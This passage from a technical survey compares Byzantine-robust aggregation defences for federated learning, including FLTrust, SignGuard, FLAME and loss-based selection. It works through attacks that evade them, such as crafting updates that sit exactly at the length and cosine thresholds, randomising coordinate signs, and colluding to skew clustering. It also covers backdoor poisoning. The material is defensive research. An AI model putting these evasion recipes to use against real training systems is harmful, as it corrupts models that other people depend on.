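Rescaling removes differences in length, so an attacker only has to choose directions. Cao and colleagues assume that the attackers know every honest update and the server's update. The attackers look for the vectors that push the aggregate furthest against the signs its coordinates would have without an attack. They start from the attack on the median and adjust each vector 100 times. Each time, they try one random direction and move the vector forwards or backwards along it, depending on the effect on the aggregate.

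The paper's results for large shares of attackers are not entirely clear. It reports that FLTrust tolerates up to 90% malicious workers on the non-IID digits under all the untargeted attacks, including this one. Its comparison across datasets lists the tolerable share under this attack as "over 40%" for the same digits, up to 60% for CIFAR-10 and up to 40% for smartphone sensor data. It is safer to plan around the lower figures.

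Even these figures depend on a weak search. The digit model has more than 100,000 weights, and 100 random directions cover very little of that space. The search also considers one round at a time, so it would miss a small shift that does harm only when repeated. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks may exist, and the later attacks that Wang and colleagues tested did far more damage.

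### What the convergence theorem leaves open

Cao and colleagues also prove a bound on the distance between the trained model and the best one, w\*. They assume that the loss is smooth, with constant L, and strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere at a rate of at least μ. The root data and all the workers' data must come from the same distribution, extreme gradients must be rare, and each worker takes one local step. For any number of malicious workers, the distance after t rounds is then, with high probability, at most

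(1 − ρ)ᵗ · ‖w₀ − w\*‖ + 12 · α · Δ₁ / ρ

where α is the learning rate and

ρ = 1 − ( √(1 − μ²/(4L²)) + 24 · α · Δ₂ + 2 · α · L )

The terms Δ₁ and Δ₂ measure the error in the server's gradient, which shrinks as the root dataset grows. If 1 − ρ is below 1, the influence of the starting point disappears as training continues, leaving only an error caused by the limited root data.

However, that condition never holds. The proof sets α = μ/(2L²), which makes the last term in the brackets equal to μ/L. For μ/L = 0.5, the bracketed sum is at least 0.97 + 0.5 = 1.47, so the first part of the bound grows by at least 47% per round. The sum exceeds 1 for every possible ratio μ/L, and changing the learning rate in the same proof does not help.

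The flaw affects the method as well as the algebra, because the zero cut-off accepts updates that are almost perpendicular to the server's. Suppose every worker in a round is Byzantine and sends the same vector, which has a cosine of 0.1 with a perfect reference of length 1. Their scores are equal and cancel out of the average, so the server takes a full-length step almost perpendicular to the reference. At a learning rate of 1/L, the loss can rise by up to 0.4/L. Only a learning rate below 0.2/L guarantees a decrease. Honest workers would reduce the effect, but a theorem that allows any number of attackers must also cover this case.

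Neural networks do not have convex losses, so the theorem would not apply to them in any case. *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (2026) claims a proof for non-convex models that covers non-IID data and rounds in which only some workers take part. Its method, BR-DRAG, also computes a trusted direction from a root dataset, but corrects workers' updates according to how far they diverge from that direction.

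### Short updates and honest minorities

Rescaling makes very short updates much longer. An update of (0.01, 0.02), for example, becomes (0.45, 0.89), about 45 times its original length. Cao and colleagues defend this by arguing that short updates are more likely to come from honest workers. But as with any normalisation, the server may be enlarging mostly noise. The variant that only shortens long updates avoids this, and it did as well as FLTrust or one point worse in every test.

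Honest workers with unusual data face a more serious problem. If 1% of users write in a certain dialect, a random root dataset of 100 examples contains none of their writing 37% of the time. If their updates are then at 95 degrees to the server's, they score zero in every round and the model learns nothing from them. When the group is small, this loss barely shows in the average test error.

*Secure and Fault Tolerant Decentralized Learning* (Prakash, Hashemi and colleagues, 2020) tested FLTrust on much more strongly non-IID data, where each worker held images from only one or a few classes. FLTrust trained stably, but its accuracy fell well short of what the server could reach by averaging only the honest updates. The paper attributes the gap to information the server loses when it judges every worker by the same root update. *Hidden Vulnerabilities in Cosine Similarity based Poisoning Defense*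 (Kasyap and Tripathy, 2022) reports weaknesses in defences that rely on the cosine score.

### A separate reference for each worker

DiverseFL, the method that Prakash and colleagues propose, compares each worker with a sample of that worker's own data. Before training, every worker sends 1% to 3% of its examples to a secure enclave on the server, a protected area of the hardware that even the server's administrator cannot read. In each round, the enclave trains on worker i's sample to obtain a guiding update vᵢ. It accepts the worker's update uᵢ if both of these hold:

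- The inner product ⟨uᵢ, vᵢ⟩ is positive, so the angle is less than 90 degrees.
- The length ratio ‖uᵢ‖/‖vᵢ‖ lies between 0.5 and 2.

The server then takes a plain average of the accepted updates. In the earlier example, if (1, 0) is the guiding update for all three workers, the direction test rejects (−20, 0) and the length test rejects (10, 17.3), so the aggregate is (0.8, 0.6). FLTrust shortens (10, 17.3) but still gives it more than a third of the weight.

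The main experiments used 23 workers, five of them faulty, and sorted the training images by class before dividing them among the workers. On handwritten digits, Prakash and colleagues plotted the inner product and length ratio for 13 workers over 1,000 rounds. The ten honest workers always had a positive inner product, and their length ratios stayed close to 1. The three faulty workers trained on wrong labels. Two of them had a positive inner product in only one round each, and the third in only three.

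On CIFAR-10, when faulty workers sent random vectors, DiverseFL reached 80.8% accuracy, compared with 81.0% for a server that knew which workers were faulty. With 17 faulty workers, both reached only 28.5%. Detection still worked, but accuracy was low because the six remaining workers held images of only some of the classes, and filtering cannot replace the missing data.

Prakash and colleagues designed DiverseFL for faults and assume that every worker follows the protocol honestly until something breaks. A malicious worker could send mislabelled examples to the enclave at the start. The enclave would then compute a guiding update that points the same way as the worker's later false updates. Even with a clean sample, an attacker could send a vector twice as long as the guiding update and almost perpendicular to it, and the server would give it full weight in the plain average.

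The method also requires workers to share some of their data, which federated learning usually tries to avoid, and the server must compute a guiding update for every worker. When workers shared 3% of their data, one enclave could serve between 38 and 105 workers without slowing down training, depending on the model and dataset.

### One score for direction and length

Mai, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Robustness of Federated Learning via Server Learning*, compare an angle filter with a score that also takes length into account. Their method, RoFSL, filters the updates, takes the geometric median of the remaining ones, clips the result and then trains the model further on the server's data. The angle filter rejects every update with a negative cosine to the server's downhill direction. The other filter gives each update u the score

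−⟨u, ∇f₀⟩ − ρ · ‖u‖²

where f₀ is the loss on the server's data and ρ is now a setting, 0.1 in most experiments. The server drops about half of the updates each round, those with the lowest scores.

The score approximates how much the update would reduce the server's loss. It has the same form as the descent inequality, with ρ in place of L/2, where L is the smoothness constant of the server's loss. If ρ is at least L/2, a positive score guarantees that the loss falls. A longer update must point closer to the downhill direction to get a positive score. In the earlier example, where (1, 0) is the downhill direction, (0.8, 0.6) scores 0.7 and (−20, 0) scores −60. The update (10, 17.3) scores −29.9, although the angle filter would accept it.

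Mai and colleagues deliberately gave the server poor data. For handwritten characters, it had 900 synthetic images in a cursive font. For CIFAR-10, it had 900 photographs from another collection, which lacked frogs, one of the ten classes. Training on these images alone gave an accuracy of about 22%. Half of the attackers reversed their updates and the other half trained on wrong labels. The server sampled 20 workers per round, from a pool of 450 for the characters and 1,000 for CIFAR-10. All the data were non-IID.

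| Dataset and weight of the server's own training | Byzantine share | No filter | Angle filter | Score with length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.05 | 0% | 74.1% | 72.9% | 71.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.05 | 30% | 66.3% | 67.3% | 70.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.05 | 60% | 9.3% | 10.9% | 53.6% |
| Characters, 1.0 | 0% | 85.5% | 61.1% | 84.5% |
| Characters, 1.0 | 30% | 82.8% | 35.6% | 84.4% |
| Characters, 1.0 | 60% | 6.8% | 20.2% | 79.6% |

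The angle filter lost 24 points on the characters even without an attack. According to Mai and colleagues, the server's own training had moved the model into a local trap of the server's loss, where the filter rejected all the workers' updates and learning stopped. Learning cannot stop this way with the score, because the server always keeps about half of the updates, even if all their scores are negative. FLTrust also rejects every update with a negative cosine, but such a trap is less likely because FLTrust does not train the global model directly on the root data.

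Filtering alone did not help. When the server did no training of its own and 30% of participants were attackers, the unfiltered geometric median reached 66.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Adding the angle filter lowered accuracy to 43.2%, and filtering by the score lowered it to 56.6%. Mai and colleagues explain that the geometric median already tolerates a minority of attackers, so the filters' main effect was to remove honest updates. They did not compare against FLTrust or test attackers who knew the filter.

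### Measuring the loss directly

A server with clean data could measure the loss of each worker's model on those data instead of testing cosine similarity and L2 norm. *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach. The server splits the losses into a low and a high group with a standard clustering algorithm, then averages the models in the low group.

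Their argument for robustness does not depend on the number of attackers. Suppose the server's loss differs from the true loss by at most δ for every possible model, and the server keeps only the model with the lowest loss. That model does at least as well on the server's data as any honest one. Its true loss is therefore at most 2δ above the average true loss of the honest models, even if an attacker sent it. The method instead averages a whole group of models, which this argument does not directly cover.

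With IID data and five of the ten workers malicious, the method kept accuracy on CIFAR-10 between 64.9% and 65.5% under wrong labels, reversed updates and added noise, compared with 67.0% without an attack. Krum's averaging variant did equally well on CIFAR-10, but it was given the number of attackers, and wrong labels halved its accuracy on handwritten digits. The attackers acted independently, but colluding attackers could exploit the clustering by having one of them send a useless model. If honest models have a loss of 0.5, the other attackers' models have a loss of 2 and the useless model has a loss of 1,000, the low-loss group contains every model except the useless one.

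*FedGreed* (Kritharakis, Makris and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem. The server sorts the models by loss and adds them to a running average one at a time, stopping as soon as another model fails to lower the average's loss. The experiments used non-IID data and again had ten workers. The table compares FedGreed's accuracy with that of Krum's averaging variant, which was again given the number of attackers.

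| Data and attack | Attackers | FedGreed | Krum, averaging variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, mildly non-IID, wrong labels | 3 | 63.2% | 49.7% |
| CIFAR-10, mildly non-IID, wrong labels | 8 | 52.5% | 6.3% |
| CIFAR-10, strongly non-IID, wrong labels | 3 | 43.5% | 23.2% |
| Clothing, strongly non-IID, added noise | 3 | 19.4% | 79.8% |

The last row shows where loss is a poor signal. A worker that holds only a few kinds of clothing trains a model that does badly on the server's mixed data, so an honest model can look as bad as a noisy one when the server tests it alone. Averaging several such honest models can still give a good model.

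Both methods also computed these losses on far more clean data than FLTrust needs. For CIFAR-10, they used 5,000 images on the server, 50 times as many as in FLTrust's usual root dataset. Neither paper tests FLTrust, so they do not establish whether loss or geometry works better with the same data.

In theory, the two approaches measure nearly the same thing when updates are short, because the change in the server's loss is almost exactly the inner product of the update and the server's gradient. The server can compute this inner product without running the worker's model. Measuring the loss adds information when updates are long enough for the curvature of the loss to matter, as they may be after many local steps.

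The geometric tests also take much less computation than measuring loss. Running one example through a fully connected network with d weights takes about d multiplications. With 100 workers and 100 root examples, the server needs roughly 300d multiplications to compute its own update and 200d to find the lengths of the workers' updates and their inner products with its own. Measuring the loss of every worker's model takes 100 × 100 × d = 10,000d, or 20 times as much as both steps combined. The gap widens if privacy rules hide the updates from the server, because measuring loss would then require running whole networks on hidden weights.

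Neither FLTrust nor loss-based selection can detect a backdoor using clean data, because a backdoored model can have an ordinary loss and its update can have an ordinary cosine similarity. FLTrust limits the length of the update that carries the backdoor. Loss-based selection has no such limit, and FedGreed may adopt a single worker's model unchanged.

A server that scores updates by geometry can still measure the loss once, on the finished aggregate. In the example above, this adds only 100d to the computation. If the loss has risen, the server can shorten the step and try again, which would correct many of the overshoots that can occur when the cosine is just above zero.

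## Combining the two tests without trusted data

Many servers have no clean data from which to compute a reference update. They have to judge the length and direction of each update by comparing the workers' updates with one another, so attackers can influence the standard they are judged by. Designs for this setting differ mainly in how they combine the two measurements, which matters when an update looks normal by one and odd by the other.

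### Four ways to join the signals

The simplest design keeps only the updates that pass both tests. Another filters updates by cosine similarity and then clips the norms of those that remain. A third treats each update's norm and cosine similarity as coordinates and keeps the largest cluster. The last combines the two values into one score and applies one threshold.

Suppose honest updates have an average length of 3.16 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and an average cosine to the reference of 0.32 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The separate tests reject updates with lengths above 4.74 or cosines below 0.1. To compute the single score, the server divides each deviation from the average by the corresponding standard deviation, then takes the square root of the sum of the two squares. It rejects updates with scores above 3.

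| Method | Length 20, cosine 0.5 | Length 3.16, cosine −0.32 | Length 4.5, cosine 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep what passes both | out | out | kept |
| Filter by direction, then clip to 3.16 | shortened | out | shortened |
| Cluster the raw values | out | probably kept | borderline |
| Single score | out (33.7) | out (6.4) | out (3.3) |

Clustering the raw values can miss the reversed update because lengths vary more than cosines. The reversed update lies only 0.64 from the centre of the honest points, and many honest updates lie further out because of their length alone. Dividing each measure by its spread would fix this.

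The single score catches the last update because its length and cosine are both moderately unusual. If the honest values follow independent bell curves, the score rejects about 1.1% of honest updates, while the two separate tests together reject about 1.5%, so the score catches this update without raising more false alarms. However, it accepts an update of ordinary length with a cosine of 0.05, which the separate direction test would reject.

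Filtering by direction and then clipping is the most lenient design towards honest workers whose updates are long, because it never discards an update for its length. It also always includes an attacker's update in the average if the direction passes the filter, though clipping limits the update to an ordinary length.

### How SignGuard works

SignGuard, from Xu and colleagues, keeps what passes both of its tests and then clips as well. Its direction test relies mainly on the signs of the coordinates. Each round has five steps:

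1. The server computes the median length M of all the updates and keeps those between 0.1 and 3.0 times M.
2. Separately, it picks a random 10% of the coordinates and computes the proportions of positive, negative and zero values in each update. The variant SignGuard-Sim adds the cosine to an estimated reference.
3. It groups the updates by these features with Mean-Shift, an algorithm that finds dense regions without a preset number of clusters, and keeps the largest group.
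4. It takes the updates that passed both the length test and the clustering.
5. It clips them to length M and averages them.

The lower limit on the norm is loose because, as Xu and colleagues argue, updates with small norms do less harm. The upper limit matters less because the last step shrinks every update whose norm is above the median.

Counting positive coordinates reveals the small shift from *A Little Is Enough*. In the noise model from earlier sections, with a million weights and bell-shaped gradient coordinates, about half of an honest update's coordinates are positive. When attackers send the honest average with every coordinate lowered by 0.3 standard deviations, only about 18% of the false update's coordinates are positive. The sample of 100,000 coordinates measures the positive share of an honest update to within a fraction of a percentage point, so the false updates are easy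 to distinguish.

Xu and colleagues also designed a hybrid attack, ByzMean. Half of the attackers send a chosen vector, and the other half send the vector that makes the plain average of all updates equal to it. With ten attackers among 50 workers and the small shift as the chosen vector, the second half must shift every coordinate by 2.7 standard deviations. In the noise model, their updates are 2.6 times as long as honest ones, which is below SignGuard's upper limit. However, almost all their coordinates are negative, so they can be detected by their signs.

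The table gives the highest accuracy reached at any point during training on CIFAR-10 in these 2021 tests, which used IID data and 50 workers, ten of them Byzantine, so a model that collapsed late in training would still have a high figure.

| Attack | Plain average | Krum, averaging variant | SignGuard | SignGuard-Sim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.2% | 93.1% | 93.0% | 93.2% |
| Small shift | 55.9% | 42.6% | 92.9% | 92.6% |
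| ByzMean | 17.2% | 50.4% | 92.5% | 92.3% |
| Min-Max | 23.8% | 21.2% | 92.6% | 92.6% |
| Reversed gradients | 79.6% | 92.4% | 88.6% | 92.5% |

SignGuard also stayed close to the undisturbed baseline when the attackers switched to a random attack at every epoch.

These results look almost perfect, but in these tests the small shift, ByzMean and Min-Max all moved every coordinate in the same direction, which is what sign proportions detect best. Attackers could instead choose at random, once for each coordinate, whether to shift it up or down, so that about half of the coordinates would stay positive. With shifts of one standard deviation, such an update would also match honest ones in length and cosine, so it would pass every test in either version. Xu and colleagues leave attacks tailored to SignGuard to future work.

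Their convergence theorem does not prove that the filter works either. It assumes that few Byzantine updates get through and that the error of the resulting aggregate is bounded, and a proof of the filter would have to establish both.

### What each part of SignGuard contributes

Xu and colleagues switched the parts of SignGuard-Sim on and off in the same CIFAR-10 setting. The reversed updates in this test were also longer than honest ones.

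| Parts in use | Random vectors | Scaled reversal | Small shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length limits | 47.41% | 44.48% | 56.74% |
| Clustering | 88.43% | 25.29% | 88.18% |
| Clipping | 55.27% | 54.29% | 45.98% |
| Length limits and clustering | 93.17% | 92.43% | 93.21% |
| Clustering and clipping | 93.11% | 93.02% | 93.17% |
| All three | 92.76% | 93.16% | 92.40% |

None of the three parts is enough alone, but clustering works well with either of the others. Adding the third brings no clear gain. Xu and colleagues keep the length limits because they need almost no computation and quickly remove extreme updates.

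The results for scaled reversal exaggerate the contrast, because the attackers multiplied their reversed gradients by 100 when the server used clustering alone but by 3 when it limited or clipped lengths. The 25.29% was therefore measured under a much stronger attack than the 44.48%.

The pattern still makes sense because neither signs nor cosines depend on an update's length, so clustering should accept about the same share of reversed updates whatever their scale. In a separate test with unscaled reversal, SignGuard-Sim accepted about one malicious update and 31 honest ones per round. In the noise model, reversing one update and multiplying it by 3 leaves the average with a component of 0.87 along the gradient, but multiplying it by 100 instead makes that component −2.2. A length limit therefore reduces the harm done when a direction test occasionally accepts a reversed update.

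Clipping alone was less accurate against the small shift than the plain average, which reached 55.9%. The false updates are short, so clipping leaves them unchanged and shortens honest ones, which probably gives the shift more relative weight. The reason length limits raise the accuracy of clustering from 88.18% to 93.21% under this attack is less clear, since the false updates should already fall within those limits.

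### What adding cosine similarity costs and gains

Adding cosine to the sign features made the server accept fewer reversed updates (10% instead of 39%) but also fewer honest ones under the small shift (77% instead of 95%). This raised the model's accuracy by almost four points against reversal and lowered it by 0.3 points under the small shift. The loss was small because, with IID data, the discarded honest updates mostly contained the same information as the others. Averaging 31 honest updates instead of 38 makes the noise in the average only about 11% larger.

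Adding Euclidean distance helped less. The server still accepted 24% of the reversed updates, though it kept more than 90% of the honest ones under the other attacks.

Xu and colleagues nonetheless call both measures "not reliable" against the strongest attacks and say that they can even impair SignGuard's filtering. Their default version omits cosine similarity, and they leave the design of a better similarity measure open. An operator who expects crude gradient reversals has good reason to use the version with cosine similarity instead.

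With non-IID data, the lost updates matter more, and even a perfect filter has a cost. Let κ limit how far any worker's own gradient lies from the gradient over everyone's data. Removing a share β of the workers can then move the average by up to

β · κ / (1 − β)

apart from noise. That is a quarter of κ if a fifth of the workers are Byzantine and two thirds of κ if two fifths are. The data of the excluded workers are simply missing.

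### How FLAME works

FLAME filters updates by direction, clips them by length and then adds noise. Nguyen and colleagues match these steps to three ways of building a backdoor. An attacker who trains heavily on poisoned data produces a model at an unusual angle, which the filter should remove. An attacker who scales up the change produces a long update, which clipping shortens. An attacker who constrains training to stay near honest models produces an update that passes both tests, which the noise is meant to counter.

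In each round, the server does the following:

1. It computes the cosine distance between every pair of models.
2. It runs HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that looks for dense groups and labels everything else an outlier. The smallest permitted cluster contains just over half of the workers, so at most one cluster can form.
3. It computes the median length S of all the updates, including the rejected ones.
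4. It clips the accepted updates to S and averages them.
5. It adds an independent random number to every weight of the new model, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation λ · S.

Including the rejected updates in the median protects the clipping from the filter's mistakes. If attackers made up most of the accepted cluster, they could control a median taken over that cluster alone.

The rule about cluster size prevents attackers from splitting into several groups to confuse the filter, as they can when the number of clusters is fixed. It also makes the filter reject many honest models. On Reddit comments, the accepted set contained no backdoored models, but 78% of the rejected models came from honest workers.

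On CIFAR-10, FLAME reduced the success rate of a backdoor built by constrained training from 81.9% to zero. Ordinary accuracy was 91.9%, compared with 92.2% without an attack or a defence. For a backdoor based on rare images, FLAME reduced the success rate from 42.8% to 4.0%, but ordinary accuracy also fell, from 84.3% to 79.3%.

The settings matter as much as the combination. Nguyen and colleagues built a naive version with two fixed clusters, a fixed clipping bound of 1.0 and a fixed amount of noise. The backdoor worked 51.9% of the time against this version, and ordinary accuracy was 60.2%. With FLAME in the same test, the backdoor never worked and ordinary accuracy was 89.9%. In another experiment, on network traffic from household devices, a fixed bound of 0.5 stopped the backdoor but reduced ordinary accuracy to zero. A bound of 10 let the backdoor succeed every time once 35% of the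 attackers' data were poisoned.

### What the noise is for

Nguyen and colleagues used the traffic data to test how much noise it took to remove a backdoor. Forty of the 100 workers were malicious. Each cell gives the backdoor's success rate, followed by ordinary accuracy.

| Noise per weight | Noise only | Filtering and noise | Filtering, clipping and noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100% / 100% | 0% / 80.5% | 0% / 100% |
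| 0.08 | 3.5% / 66.7% | 0% / 66.7% | 0% / 100% |
| 0.10 | 0% / 54.2% | 0% / 66.1% | 0% / 87.6% |

Noise alone stops the backdoor only at a level that ruins the model. After filtering and clipping, a tenth of that noise is enough. The table has no row for filtering and clipping without noise, so it doesn't show whether the noise was necessary in this case.

An attack designed to fool the filter gives better evidence for the later steps, clipping and noise. Each of 80 malicious workers among 200 poisoned a random share of its data, between 5% and 20%, so that no gap separated their models from the honest ones. With filtering alone, the backdoor worked every time. The full method reduced its success rate to zero, although the reported rates imply that the server accepted about 75 of the 80 malicious models and only about 40 of the 120 honest ones. Clipping and noise together stopped the backdoor,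 but the experiment does not separate their effects. In another test that varied only the amount of noise, more noise reduced both backdoor success and ordinary accuracy.

How the noise works is less clear than these results suggest. For images, Nguyen and colleagues set λ to 0.001. Spread over the 2.7 million weights of their classifier, the noise vector has length

0.001 · S · √2,700,000 ≈ 1.6 · S

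and is therefore longer than a typical update. But along any one fixed direction, its standard deviation is only S/1,000. A single attacker among 100 workers can move the average by S/100 in a direction of its choice, ten times as far, and can repeat the push every round. The noise does not cancel the attackers' change. It may instead disturb the whole network enough to break a backdoor that works by a narrow margin, while ordinary behaviour survives because most workers reinforce it.

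The formal argument offers little support. It relies on differential privacy, under which one training example can change the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, apart from a small chance of failure. Nguyen and colleagues set ε to 3,705 for images, which makes the factor too large to rule anything out. The length of the noise also grows with the square root of the number of weights. At the same λ, a model with 72 billion weights would receive noise 268 times as long as a typical update, so an operator would have to choose the noise level again by experiment.

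In FLAME's own tests on strongly non-IID images, the backdoor's success rate was zero even when the filter no longer detected the attackers. This protection did not extend to untargeted attacks, which reduced the model's accuracy to the level of guessing in later tests by Wang and colleagues when each worker held only half of the image classes.

### Several measurements in one score

A single score needs a rule for weighing measurements with different scales. Huang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-metrics adaptively identifies backdoors in Federated learning*, derive the weights from the updates themselves. For each worker, the server measures three features of the trained model wᵢ relative to the starting model w₀:

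- the L2 norm of the update wᵢ − w₀,
- its L1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute values of its coordinates (also called the Manhattan norm), and
- the cosine similarity between w₀ and wᵢ.

For each feature, the server adds up the worker's absolute differences from all the other workers. The three sums form a vector x, and the score is

δ = √( xᵀ · Σ⁻¹ · x )

where Σ is the covariance matrix of these vectors, which records how much each sum varies and how strongly the sums vary together. The server averages the least divergent updates. Dividing by Σ, a step called whitening, puts the features on a common scale and prevents two measurements of nearly the same thing from counting twice. The weights change every round with the updates.

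Huang and colleagues prefer the L1 norm because, they argue, Euclidean distances become meaningless in many dimensions. They show that the gap between the largest and smallest L1 norms grows faster with the number of dimensions d than the same gap for L2 norms, by a factor of √d. But the L1 norm also grows faster by the same factor, so the gap is no larger relative to the norm, and whitening removes the difference in scale anyway.

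Comparing the L1 and L2 norms also reveals a change concentrated in a few weights, which neither of the usual tests detects. An attacker can shift a single weight by 3 and keep an ordinary L2 norm and cosine similarity. In the noise model with a million weights, this false update has an L1 norm of about 800, compared with about 2,500 for an honest update.

The cosine feature carries little information about an update's direction because it compares full weights. If an honest update is orthogonal to w₀, its exact reverse has the same cosine and norms, so none of the three features distinguishes the two.

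The method targets backdoors, for which exact reversal is not the main concern. Against an attack that combines rare inputs with a limit on the update's length, Huang and colleagues report a backdoor success rate of 3.06%, the lowest among the defences they compared.

*MUDGUARD* uses an adjusted cosine that is meant to capture length and direction in one similarity. The server subtracts a mean from the updates, then computes the cosine between each pair. This gives every worker a row of similarities to all the others, and the server clusters the workers by the Euclidean distance between their rows. According to the paper, the clusters are clearer than with plain cosines.

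The description does not specify which mean the server subtracts, and this determines whether the adjusted cosine reflects length. If the server subtracts the average of each update's own coordinates, length has no effect, because doubling an update changes none of its similarities. If it subtracts the average update over all workers, length affects the result. For example, for three updates with the same direction and lengths 1, 1.2 and 3, every plain cosine is 1, but after subtraction the longest has a cosine of −1 to both of the others.

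That subtraction also removes the gradient that honest workers share. With 50 honest workers, IID data and no attack, only their noise remains, and the cosine between two workers is about −0.02. Their rows are then about 1.44 apart. The paper recommends treating two workers as neighbours only if their rows are less than √2 (about 1.41) apart, so no honest worker would have a neighbour.

The choice of distance can matter as much as the choice of features. *MARS* (2025), a backdoor detector, normally compares models by Wasserstein distance, which ignores the order of the values. Under one backdoor attack on CIFAR-10, MARS flagged every malicious update and no honest ones. With only the distance changed to cosine, it flagged 32.5% of the malicious updates and 58.1% of the honest ones. With Euclidean distance, it flagged 35.0% and 51.3%, respectively.

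### A pipeline that outsiders can verify

Workers normally have to trust the server to apply its own rule. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* lets them check. The server publishes cryptographic proofs that it computed the cosines, applied the threshold and averaged the accepted updates correctly. Medians and pairwise comparisons are expensive to prove, so the protocol uses simpler operations:

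1. Each worker normalises its update and commits to its original length separately.
2. The server adds up the normalised updates to form the reference.
3. It computes each update's cosine to this reference and rejects those below the threshold.
4. It multiplies the accepted updates by their original lengths and averages them.

Normalising prevents one long vector from dominating the reference. But the last step restores every update's original length, and the aggregation rule sets no upper limit on it. An update of length 20 with an acceptable cosine therefore enters the average at full length, just as it would under a direction test alone. A limit should be easy to add, because the protocol already commits each worker to a length and proves that other numbers lie within given ranges.

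An optional weighting makes the gap more serious because it gives an update with cosine c the weight 1/(1 − c), which grows without bound as c approaches 1. Suppose one of 50 workers knows the gradient g and sends 20g. In the noise model, this update has a cosine of 0.93 to the reference and a weight of 13.8, compared with 0.34 and 1.5 for an honest worker's update. With the original lengths restored, the aggregate would be about four times as long as the gradient.

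The paper reports an average accuracy loss below 4% under the attacks it tested, and proofs that take minutes to create and check.

### Dependence on an honest majority

Without trusted data, all these methods define normal updates by what most workers send. FLAME keeps a cluster that must contain more than half of the workers, so if the attackers form that majority, the server keeps their updates. In tests with between 25% and 60% malicious workers, FLAME stopped the backdoors below 50% and failed above it. At exactly 50%, the filter accepted all workers.

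Honest workers must be a majority of those sampled in every round, not only of the whole population. A server that samples few workers will sometimes draw a malicious majority by chance.

An honest majority may also not be enough when workers have non-IID data. SignGuard keeps the largest cluster, which can contain fewer than half of the updates. If 40 honest workers split into five clusters of eight, ten attackers sending identical updates would form the largest cluster. FLAME would not accept those ten as a cluster, but it may then find no cluster at all.

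Noise creates a similar problem for the verifiable pipeline, which assumes that at most half of the workers are malicious. Each normalised honest update contributes 0.32 along the true gradient, because the rest is noise. An attacker who knows the gradient and sends its exact reverse contributes −1. In the noise model, 13 such attackers among 50 workers are enough to make the reference point away from the true gradient. The attackers' updates then have a cosine of 0.22 with the reference, while honest updates have 0.08. With the threshold at the mean cosine of 0.12, the server keeps the attackers and rejects the honest workers, although three quarters of the workers are honest.

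*MUDGUARD* is the exception, because its server never identifies the honest cluster. It averages each cluster separately and returns the result only to that cluster's members. If the clustering separates malicious workers from honest ones, even a malicious majority harms only its own model. The paper reports an average accuracy 0.8% below undisturbed training and backdoor success rates of at most 5%, including under an attack designed against the method.

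The drawback is that training produces several models. Honest workers with unusual data may end up in a small cluster whose model doesn't learn from the other workers' data. An operator who wants to release one model must still choose among the clusters' models, and can't do so from the updates alone without trusted data or an honest majority.

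## Measuring how well a combined detector works

SignGuard, FLAME and FLTrust all did well in their designers' experiments, but those experiments used different attacks, data and proportions of attackers. An operator who wants to choose between them, or to know whether a second test adds anything to the first, has to run them under the same conditions and measure more than the final model's accuracy.

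### The order of the runs

A useful evaluation changes one thing at a time:

1. Train without attackers, once with plain averaging and once with the full detector.
2. Add the attackers and train with plain averaging.
3. Repeat the attack with only the length test, then with only the direction test.
4. Repeat it with both tests.
5. Replace the attackers with ones who know both thresholds.

The first step is to measure how much the detector reduces accuracy when every worker is honest. Shejwalkar and colleagues trained on non-IID CIFAR-10 data from 1,000 workers without any attack. Plain averaging and a limit on update length both reached 86.6% accuracy, and Krum's averaging variant reached 86.2%, but Krum itself reached only 46.9%. Testing without an attack can also reveal gains unrelated to attackers, such as Bulyan's improvement with cosine distance.

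Each experiment needs to be repeated several times. In the experiments of García-Márquez and colleagues, layer-by-layer Krum reached 71.2% on non-IID celebrity photographs without an attack and 84.1% with one. The attack mislabelled data, which is very unlikely to have helped. The 13-point difference probably reflects chance variation between runs, and it is larger than many published gains.

The second step checks that the attack is worth defending against. If plain averaging survives it, a detector that flags nobody will look excellent.

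In the third and fourth steps, the attack has to stay the same, unlike in SignGuard's ablation, and so does the false alarm rate. If each test wrongly flags 5% of honest updates and the errors are independent, flagging every update that fails either test raises the rate to 9.75%. Part of the combination's extra detection then comes from being stricter. To keep the combined rate at about 5%, each test should flag about 2.5% of honest updates.

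García-Márquez and colleagues always paired cosine distance with clipping to the median length, so their results cannot show how much each contributed.

Shejwalkar and colleagues describe an attack that can serve as a template for the last step. The attacker trains the current model to increase its loss on clean data, then rescales the resulting update to do as much damage as the server's rule allows. When the server limits the length of updates to τ, they assume that the attacker knows τ and sends an update of exactly that length.

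A direction test adds a second constraint. Let r be the server's reference, scaled to length 1, and c the lowest cosine it accepts. The attacker can take the part of the harmful update at right angles to r, scale it to length 1 to get p, and send

τ · ( c · r + √(1 − c²) · p )

This vector has length τ and cosine c, so it passes both tests. The detection rate is zero by design, and the run measures how much damage an accepted update can do. Low damage is only weak evidence of robustness, since another choice of p might do more damage. FLTrust's adaptive attack had the same limitation.

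### Four numbers to record

- The detection rate is the share of Byzantine updates that the server flags.
- The false positive rate is the share of honest updates that it flags.
- The accuracy loss is the accuracy of plain averaging without attackers minus the accuracy of the defended model under attack.
- Backdoor success is the share of the attacker's chosen inputs to which the model gives the attacker's label. A clean model also makes this mistake occasionally, so its rate is the baseline.

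The first two numbers apply to filters. For a rule that assigns weights, such as FLTrust, the operator can record the share of the total weight that goes to Byzantine updates.

The measured accuracy loss depends on the baseline. Shejwalkar and colleagues define attack impact as the drop from a model's best accuracy without an attack to its best accuracy with one. If both figures come from the same aggregation rule, a rule that falls from 46.9% to 46% has an impact of less than one point, even though its accuracy is 40 points below that of plain averaging. Using the best accuracy from any round also hides a collapse late in training.

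Final accuracy can make a poor detector look good. A weak attack may do little damage even when the detector misses it. With IID data, rejecting many honest updates barely lowers accuracy, and a backdoor leaves accuracy almost unchanged.

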